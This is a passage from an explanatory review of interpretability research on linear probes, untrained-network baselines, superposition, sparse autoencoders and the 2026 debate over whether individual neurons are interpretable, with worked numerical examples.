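In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen and colleagues argue that even a well-controlled linear probe shows less than people often assume. Part of their argument is mathematical. Many smooth quantities, such as an object's position, can be written as a weighted average over a huge collection of simple random functions of the input, such as waves with random directions and frequencies. A layer with d random features contains a sample of d functions from this collection, so a linear probe can estimate the quantity by averaging over the sample, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinion from a survey.

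The expected squared error is at most

K²R² / d

where K is the largest value a feature can take and R measures how large the weights have to be. R is greater for quantities that are hard to build from these functions. If K is 1 and R is 4, the bound is 0.16 for 100 features and 0.016 for 1,000. With enough features, a linear probe will succeed although nothing in the layer was learned.

An experiment is needed to find out whether the 768 numbers in a typical vector are enough, because the theorem doesn't cover this. The theorem does show that a probe can score highly on two very different kinds of state. In the first, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the chosen properties account for most of the variation between states, and the states lie close to a flat surface. In the second, the properties account for little of the variation.

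### Predicting the state from the property

To tell these apart, Kutluozen and colleagues use three measurements alongside the ordinary "forward" R².

**Reverse predictivity** turns the probe around. A linear model predicts the whole state from the properties, and reverse R² is the share of the state's total variance that it explains. There is a ceiling on this value. Predictions from r independent properties can vary in at most r dimensions, and no r dimensions contain more variance than the first r principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. The ceiling is therefore

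C = variance in the first r components / total variance

and dividing reverse R² by C gives the share of the attainable variance that the properties explain.

**Spectral concentration** measures how much of the leading components the properties account for. The researcher keeps the first r components, rescales each to the same variance, and calculates what share of each component, on average, is a linear function of the properties.

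**Transfer** measures whether a probe still works when the conditions change, for instance when the same scenes appear in another visual style.

Suppose a layer has 51 uncorrelated activations. Two record a ball's horizontal and vertical position, each with variance 1. The other 49 each have variance 2 and depend on other things, such as texture.

- Forward R² is 1, because a probe can read the two position activations exactly.
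- Reverse R² is 2 / (2 + 98) = 0.02, because position explains 2 of the 100 units of variance.
- The ceiling is 4/100 = 0.04, since the two largest components have variance 2 each. Position therefore reaches half of the attainable share.
- Spectral concentration is 0, because neither of those components has anything to do with position.

A probe would give a perfect score to a layer that is almost entirely about something else.

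The researchers first tried the measurements on a small simulated problem. They drew pairs of numbers, passed each pair through 256 fixed random waves, and gave the result to a two-layer network, which learned to report the original pair. One version of the training penalised large weights and the other did not. For layers of 1,024 units, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the probe's training range |
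|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with penalty | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The forward probe couldn't distinguish the networks because untrained layers already had a forward R² near 1 at a width of about 100 units. The penalty probably matters because reading a pair from directions with little variance takes large weights, so penalising large weights pushes the pair into the directions with the most variance.

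### DINOv3

The main experiment applied the measurements to DINOv3 Base, using the drawn scenes of four people and two animals described earlier. The 12 properties were the horizontal position and depth of each figure. One visual style has a dolphin and a turtle, and the other has two horses. The results for the CLS token were:

| Measurement | DINOv3 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
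| Forward R², with the penalty tuned for each network | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, first style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when a probe transfers between styles | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The first two rows show that a fixed penalty on the probe's weights can make a baseline unfair. The untrained copy's activations vary much less than DINOv3's, so the penalty restricts its probe more. Tuning the penalty doubled the baseline's R² and barely changed DINOv3's. The untrained copy still did worse, so 768 random features aren't enough to match a trained network here. The original gap was largest for the small animals, at 0.87 against 0.17.

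Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer between styles their strongest evidence of learned structure. With averaged patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap between the trained and untrained networks barely changed. These correlations ignore errors of scale, though. After the researchers rescaled the predictions from the CLS token to suit the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

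They conclude that DINOv3 lies between the two extremes, and five other vision transformers gave similar results. In photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, two pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, while untrained copies reached 7% to 11%. A low share is not necessarily a defect, because a general-purpose encoder should represent much more than where six figures are standing. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

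In the researchers' control, a linear probe on the raw pixels of the scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32, recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than DINOv3. Position also reached 42% of the ceiling in the pixels, against 31% in DINOv3's CLS token when averaged over both styles. Each figure moves only within its own lane, which probably makes its position easy to read from the pixels. Training may therefore have preserved information that random layers degrade, rather than making hidden information readable. When the researchers drew two faces that could appear anywhere, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every property, even with the pretrained model.

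On simpler datasets, reverse R² can be higher for the untrained network. On dSprites, DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.42, against 0.16 for the untrained network, but a reverse R² of only 0.09, against 0.61. Position and size account for much of the variation between pictures of one shape on a plain background, so an untrained network whose representation stays close to its input scores well. High scores therefore don't show that a network learned a linear world model. Kutluozen and colleagues treat the measurements only as necessary conditions.

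Low scores are also limited evidence. They show that the chosen properties do not linearly dominate the state, but the network may still represent them well in some other form. Reverse R² gives little weight to properties on directions with low variance, and it penalises properties that the state encodes along a curve. Suppose a layer has two activations, cos t and sin t, where t is an angle spread evenly around a circle. The state records the angle perfectly and contains nothing else, but a linear model that predicts the state from t, measured from −π to π, has a reverse R² of only 0.30. If the researcher supplies the sine and cosine of t as the properties, the score rises to 1. In real models, changing how the properties were coded reversed the result of the comparison in two of six pairings of a model with a simple dataset.

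Reverse R² is worth reporting to support the claim that a property is one of the main ways a network organises its inputs, but it isn't needed for the weaker claim that information about the property is available.

### Features that a probe misses

A linear probe can also fail on a feature that the network stores along a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one, the linear representation hypothesis and linear accessibility. Linear accessibility is the claim that a linear probe can recover the strength of each feature.

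Suppose a layer with two activations stores three features: red as (1, 0), round as (0, 1) and large as (−1, −1). Suppose also that no object has all three.

| Object | State | Red? |
|---|---|---|
| Red and round | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Round and large | (−1, 0) | No |
| Red and large | (0, −1) | Yes |

A researcher trains a probe on the first two kinds of object. The probe classifies an object as red if 2x + y is more than 0.5, where x and y are the two activations. This boundary is halfway between the states for the two kinds. For a red, large object, 2x + y is −1, so the probe wrongly classifies it as not red. A probe that read only x could classify all three kinds correctly, but the training examples give no reason to prefer it.

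In other cases no linear probe works. Suppose the features vary in strength and the task is to detect red above 0.5. Red at 0.6 with round at 0.4 gives (0.6, 0.4), and red at 0.6 with large at 0.4 gives (0.2, −0.4). The midpoint of these two states is (0.4, 0), which is also the state for red alone at 0.4. Any linear probe that correctly classifies the first two states as above 0.5 must wrongly classify the midpoint as above 0.5 too. A non-linear method can still find the right answer, because if at most two features are present and their strengths are positive, only red alone at 0.4 produces (0.4, 0).

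Garg and colleagues prove that this gap grows quickly. If up to k of m features are active, a non-linear method needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, and a linear one needs nearly k², with logarithmic factors in both. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million features with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear, compared with the roughly 4,000 that many transformers have.

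That comparison overstates the limits of probes, because the k² result requires one linear map to recover every feature accurately for every possible combination. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the limit is on how many features are active together, since a linear map can still read an exponential number of possible features if few are active. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k is enough if a probe only has to work with high probability.

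In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect whether one feature was above 0.5, withholding some combinations of features from training. The probe was 83% accurate on the withheld combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for the few dictionary vectors that best reconstruct each individual state, reached 92% when there were at most 500 features. With the true dictionary it reached about 97%, so the states contained the information. With many more features, sparse coding could no longer learn a good dictionary and did worse than the probe.

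On text classification with the language model Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding scored 95.8% and the probe scored 95.6%. But that test used combinations of concepts that also appeared in training. No public benchmark for natural text withholds combinations of concepts from training, so nobody knows how often probes on real language models fail on new combinations.

A probe's weights also may not point in the same direction as the feature. If a layer stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), the probe that isolates "cat" has weights (1, −1), because its output must not depend on "happy". Adding the probe's weights to a state is therefore not a reliable way to add "cat".

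### Treating a probe result as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for that number. The paper reproduces the error with an untrained copy of BERT. It tests principal components in each layer for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film reviews, and some pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

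Correcting for the number of tests fixes that example, but it would not fix the sentiment probes described earlier, which really did beat guessing but did no better on BERT than on untrained copies. The paper's remedy is to treat any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. For a linear probe, the question is which label goes with each input, the allowed explanations are linear functions of the state, and the error is the share of wrong labels.

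The paper then distinguishes four problems, which for a probe might look like this:

- **Estimation error:** the score changes with the sample of examples or the random seed.
- **Misspecification:** no allowed probe fits well, for instance because the property lies on a ring and the probe is linear.
- **Non-identifiability:** different probes fit equally well, such as one for red and one for cubes when every red object is a cube.
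- **A mismatched claim:** the researcher measures whether a property can be decoded, but reports that the network computes it.

More data and repeated runs help with the first problem, and comparisons with untrained networks help with much of the last. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem because more precise estimates don't resolve it. Researchers have to restrict the allowed explanations or ask questions that distinguish between them, as a test on red balls would. When they can do neither, they should report all the explanations that fit.

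The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity and adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. The reply seems right, but the framework doesn't determine which untrained network or new combinations to use, and the results above depended heavily on such choices.

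The checks take little compute. Twenty untrained copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and a researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling stored activations without running the network again. The paper exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses. A researcher might reasonably try hundreds of probes, as long as they test any promising result on new data before reporting it.

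## Finding the units: neurons and sparse dictionaries

A probe can only find a property that somebody has already named and labelled. To discover what else a network represents, researchers take small parts of it, the simplest being a single neuron, and work out what each part responds to. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead trained a second network to find better units, because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, a widely read essay argued that most neurons are interpretable after all.

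In work on transformers, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the state, multiplied by its activation. Apart from a constant, the MLP's whole contribution is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where each a is a neuron's activation and each w is its output vector. Researchers can describe a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds, and the two descriptions don't always match.

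### What activates a neuron

The oldest method, used in the filter study that Isola described, is to look at the inputs that activate a neuron most. If the top twenty pictures all show dogs' faces, the neuron may detect dogs' faces or only fur, so any guess about what it detects needs to be tested on new examples.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used such a test on 100 neurons per model. An automated procedure described each neuron, then used the description to classify 20 held-out examples. The average accuracy for an ordinary small language model was 56.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the descriptions barely helped. Accuracy was 86.6% for a much wider model that set all but its strongest activations to zero. Widening the model without this restriction gave only 66.7%. The restricted model's neurons included one for planning verbs, such as "brainstorm", and one for the moral at the end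 of a story.

For image models, researchers can also create a picture that excites a neuron, a method called feature visualisation. They start from random noise, keep the weights fixed, and repeatedly change the pixels x in the direction that raises the activation a:

x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x

This is the calculation used in training, applied to the picture instead of the weights. Without further limits, it tends to produce noise that activates the neuron but has no recognisable content, so researchers penalise noisy pixels or require that the picture still activate the neuron when shifted slightly. The resulting picture can show which of two things the neuron responds to when they always occur together in the photographs, such as dogs and grass.

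But these optimised images can be hard to interpret. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs, which were meant as a baseline.

Neither method scales to hundreds of thousands of neurons if people have to inspect each one. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the work by having GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron from passages marked with its activations. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activations. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts, the explanations captured more than half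 the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%.

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this score to vision, where there are no words to mark:

1. Take the ten pictures that activate a unit most, cut each into a grid, and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Give a language model the captions for five of the pictures, with the unit's activation at each square scaled from 0 to 10, and ask what the active squares have in common.
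3. Give a language model this explanation, with captions from the other five pictures and from five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation at each square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

They used the score on units from a second network, but the procedure would be the same for neurons. One weakness is that half the test pictures are random. If a unit responds only to spaniels, the explanation "dogs" can still score well, because random pictures rarely contain a dog of another breed.

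### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has activations.

Suppose a layer has two activations and stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), round at (−½, 0.87) and large at (−½, −0.87). Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −½. Reading each feature with a dot product, as before, gives:

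| Present | State | Red | Round | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Red and round | (½, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted −½ is called interference. When only red is present, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference. When red and round are both present, each halves the other's reading. When all three are present, the state is the same as when none are.

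How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present in only 0.7%. A layer that stored two features on separate axes would have no interference, but it would miss the third feature in 5% of inputs, so superposition causes errors less often. If each feature were present in half of all inputs, two or more would be present half the time, and the advantage would disappear.

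In this layer, the first activation depends on all three features, so it is polysemantic. But finding a polysemantic neuron isn't enough to show that a layer uses superposition to store more features than it has neurons. If a layer stored only red at (0.71, 0.71) and round at (0.71, −0.71), the two directions would be perpendicular and wouldn't interfere, yet both activations would still respond to both features.

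### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer's features lie along directions that don't match its neurons, a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, can search for them. It has an encoder, which turns a state h into a long list of strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from them:

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W₂z + b

The columns of W₂ are the dictionary vectors, and b and c are learned constants. There are usually many more dictionary vectors than activations in the layer. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to lower

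L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

averaged over many states. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises large strengths, so most end up at zero, and λ sets the balance. Training usually holds the dictionary vectors at length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller.

Suppose an SAE has already learned the three directions from the last example and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder. Let b be zero, let each number in c be −0.1, and let λ be 0.2:

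| Step | Red at strength 2 | Red and round, each at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State h | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Before the ReLU | 1.9, −1.1, −1.1 | 0.4, 0.4, −1.1 |
| Strengths z | 1.9, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Rebuilt state ĥ | (1.9, 0) | (0.2, 0.35) |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Penalty | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Loss | 0.39 | 0.52 |

In the first case the SAE finds the right feature but understates its strength. A strength of exactly 2 would reduce the error to zero, but the penalty would be 0.40, making the loss slightly higher. In the second case the encoder is at fault. Strengths of 0.8 for red and round would have lowered the loss to 0.36, but the encoder makes a single pass and can't search for better strengths. Either fault can produce a poor result on real activations, even if the dictionary is correct.

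Top-K SAEs avoid the first problem. They keep the k largest strengths, set the rest to zero and drop the penalty, but someone has to choose k. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 language studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A Top-K SAE recovered 98.4% of them when k was 20 and 23.4% when k was 50. Nobody knows the right k for a language model. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a threshold for each feature and set strengths below it to zero.

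After training, researchers describe each dictionary vector as they would a neuron, from the inputs that activate it. Two common faults make these descriptions unreliable. In splitting, several vectors share one concept. Several vectors may also share a feature that lies along a curve. In absorption, a specialised vector takes over from a general one on some inputs. For example, a vector for dogs might stay inactive on pictures of poodles because the vector for poodles already includes everything that dogs have in common. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is missing.

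### Reconstruction and what it misses

The usual first measurement of an SAE is how much of the state it rebuilds. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared several designs on language models and image generators. They also measured whether dictionary vectors are different enough to tell apart. Their condition comes from the theory of sparse signals:

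μ < 1/(2K − 1)

where μ is the greatest similarity between two vectors and K is the number active at once. For the three directions above, μ is ½. The condition holds when K is 1, since the limit is 1, but fails when K is 2, since the limit is then ⅓. Hu and colleagues use a measure of similarity adapted to the network's own states, and their score is the highest quantile at which the condition holds. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, the averages over six layers were:

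| Dictionary | R² | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made, 65,000 vectors | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| Top-K | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU, the paper's own design, also allows negative strengths. It had the best average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Reconstruction was worse in the image generator Stable Diffusion, where R² ranged from 63.8 for ReLU to 85.5 for BiJumpReLU, but R² reached 96.0 in a newer generator, FLUX.2. The weaker reconstruction may therefore have more to do with Stable Diffusion than with images in general.

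The layer's own axes reconstructed the states well but did badly on distinguishability. This comparison provides little evidence about neurons as defined above, because Hu and colleagues treat the coordinates of the state as the neurons, not the output vectors of an MLP's hidden units.

A good R² also doesn't guarantee that a particular property survives. Suppose one SAE gets the first of two coordinates wrong by 0.5 and another gets the second wrong by 0.5. Both have a squared error of 0.25, but a probe for the first coordinate is thrown off only by the first SAE's error. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) uses a similar example and adds a loss term that preserves the predictions of linear probes. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the distortion of those predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without worsening reconstruction. In another model, Pythia, it didn't improve probes limited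 to a few features, so the SAE kept more readable information without sorting it into cleaner concepts.

### Human concepts, repeated runs and simple probes

Hu and colleagues compared their features with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings into basic components. A few features matched a component directly, but more often one component corresponded to several features in different layers. They interpret the features as finer-grained than human concepts, but the SAE may instead be splitting concepts in ways that the network doesn't.

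In the vision study, Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on patch vectors from DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer, and scored them with the description test, which they also validated in a user study. They compared this score with standard measures, including R², the number of active features, the similarity between dictionary vectors, and a "monosemanticity score" based on the similarity of the pictures that activate a feature most. The standard measures correlated neither with one another nor with the description score. Good reconstruction and few active features are therefore not enough to show that people can understand the features.

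This is easier for language researchers, because text comes in words and they can see exactly which ones activate a feature. They have used description scores since 2023. Many vision researchers train SAEs on one vector per picture, which doesn't show which part of the picture activated a feature. Chiaburu and colleagues had to use patches and captions, and the size of the caption grid affects the quality of the explanations. In the language survey, a description counts as well supported if it also works on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. For example, a feature for French legal terms should not activate on other French text.

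In both fields, SAEs can learn different features when they are retrained. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, only about 30% appeared in every run. Vision researchers responded to the same problem with "archetypal" SAEs, whose dictionary vectors must be weighted averages of real activations. A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, since a large dictionary can divide the same states in several ways, but it is hard to call it the network's own unit. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence doesn't settle what a feature means either.

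When researchers already know what they want to find, an SAE often adds little. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two text classification studies that seem to disagree. One reported an advantage for SAE features over the state at the last token. The other pooled SAE features across the text and found that the features' advantage shrank when the ordinary probe could also pool with attention. In a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, a direction from a difference of averages scored 84.5, and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

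These comparisons test only one use of a dictionary. A probe for French can't reveal a feature that nobody expected, and Lamsiyah and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may be worth using for exploration even where probes are more accurate.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

The random-network baseline is as important for SAEs as for probes. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and, in several settings, got usual overall scores similar to those for trained models. Random layers preserve the identity of words, so a feature that fires only on "Tuesday" could have an accurate description even if the model had learned nothing about Tuesdays.

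Still, some SAE features of trained models clearly reflect something learned, particularly those that depend on the meaning of a whole passage. An average score over thousands of features can hide these among features for single words. A fair comparison would report the kinds of feature found in each network as well as the average score. It could also randomise parts of the SAE instead of the language model, to test whether training the dictionary made any difference.

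None of the standard measures that Chiaburu and colleagues examined includes an untrained vision network. The probe results for DINOv3 suggest that this omission matters, because an untrained copy of the model can preserve a lot of information about simple pictures.

### The cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that challenges the reason for training dictionaries. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and co-wrote some of the early papers on polysemantic neurons.

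The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape after looking again at the pictures that activated it most, which included seemingly unrelated cats' faces and fronts of cars. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and a car seen from an angle narrows towards one corner. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

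These extra cases matter because anyone can invent a label that covers two things. "V shape" also predicts a response to flames and none to shells, so these cases could have shown the label to be wrong. A harder test would use cats photographed so that no V is visible, and plain drawings of Vs.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a weaker claim than calling the neuron simply a V detector. It answers the objection that the grouping is arbitrary, but you still can't tell from this neuron alone whether the picture contains a cat.

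The essay also reinterprets a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata had once thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover, but a second look showed that no later neuron reads that combination. When Cammarata retrained the classifier with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars of all kinds, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

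Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One language neuron began with "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final list looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the steps. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes a description of another neuron, which responds to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

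### Counting neurons with one main job

In the essay's audit of GPT-2 XL, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The 2023 project had explained 1.7% of the model's neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent model, the preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

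A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Qwen's neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit counts each sign separately. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated meaning when negative would therefore count as two clean poles.

According to a footnote, the share of neurons with "one main job" depends on how far down the list of activations one looks and on what one groups together. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata counts as offshoots of the same job. The audit tool had also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron, but it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong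 activations counted. All these percentages are rough, according to the essay.

The 1.7% and 70% figures therefore can't be compared directly as a measure of progress, as thezvi also points out. In 2023 an explanation had to predict more than half the variance in a neuron's activations, while the new audit requires only that the activations have a main theme. Better tools and an easier standard both raise the figure. Applying the 2023 score to descriptions written with current tools would show how much each contributes.

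### Objections and the technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The footnote gives this objection considerable support.

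Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to something quite different when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Even accurate descriptions of every individual neuron can't rule this out. SAE features have the same problem, so it is a reason to doubt claims of full understanding but not a reason to prefer dictionaries.

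Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero in each run raised the model's loss on text by only 2.9%, which suggests that most of the weak activations do little.

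Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers scored them in three ways:

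- **Detection:** a judge model with the description could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation:** replacing a deleted neuron with activations predicted from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, when only strong activations counted.
- **Synthesis:** text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

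The third test is the text equivalent of an optimised image, and a vague description is unlikely to pass it. The detection test is easier to pass because random text is unlikely to resemble what the neuron detects. The simulation score covers a neuron's strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues find account for most of its influence, but it doesn't answer Nanda's question about the weaker ones.

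inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the first result on 23 models. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the researchers fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. Larger models may have narrower neurons, as Cammarata argues, yet anyone who wants to explain a single prediction has more of them to examine.

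The 92.2% figure also left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked for this effect in Goodfire's model and plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

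Some apparent polysemanticity disappears when researchers look at a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

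This standard differs from Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one concept in each context and still add different concepts in different contexts. Facts were also spread across neurons, so changing one usually meant editing many neurons, although most of these had a recognisable connection to the fact.

### What would decide between them

An MLP computes its output the same way an SAE's decoder does, by multiplying a fixed vector for each unit by that unit's strength and adding the results. Neurons are therefore already a dictionary, one that reconstructs the MLP's output exactly and changes only when the model does. A learned dictionary has reconstruction error and varies between training runs, so it has to compensate by using fewer units, or units that are easier to describe.

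Dictionaries' advantage in needing fewer units is smaller than it once seemed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, who traced how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects and found that circuits built from neurons were about as small and as faithful to the model as circuits built from SAE features. This is a narrow task, though, and a comparison on ordinary text could turn out differently. Other researchers use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what an MLP does to its input instead of rebuilding a state. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle.

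To compare descriptions fairly, one team would have to describe neurons and SAE features from the same layer, with the same tools and effort. The test examples should include near misses and ordinary activations as well as the strongest ones. Random directions and the units of an untrained copy of the model should go through the same procedure, since a capable language model may find a theme in almost any list. If neurons scored as well as SAE features on these tests, there would be little reason to train a dictionary for MLPs.

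A description's score could depend on the test inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that one purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate a model's behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that holds on ordinary web text may fail on the rare prompts that matter most. Researchers could write descriptions from one kind of text and score them on another, such as code or a language absent from the first set.

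Answering Nanda's question about completeness requires testing many units at once. Tigges and colleagues restored one neuron at a time from its description. Researchers could instead replace the activation of every neuron in a layer with its predicted value. Small errors could add up, and the remaining behaviour would show how much of the layer the descriptions explain. They could test a dictionary the same way, counting its reconstruction error as unexplained.

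The right unit may also be a group of neurons or SAE features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a unit's meaning as the set of inputs that activate it. If one unit responds to tigers and cars and another to tigers and cats, each looks polysemantic on its own, but only tigers activate both. If later layers respond to the pair, describing each unit separately misses what the network uses.

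Practical detection may not require settling whether neurons or sparse dictionaries provide better units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for detecting harmful text without using any labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

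Some states also can't be fully broken down into neurons. The state at a full stop, or a class token's final vector, is a sum of contributions from many layers, including attention, which has no neurons of this kind. Tracing such a state back to the neurons that contributed to it leaves out what attention added. A learned dictionary is still the more direct method for these states, even if Cammarata is right about MLPs.

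## Turning an internal state back into images or text

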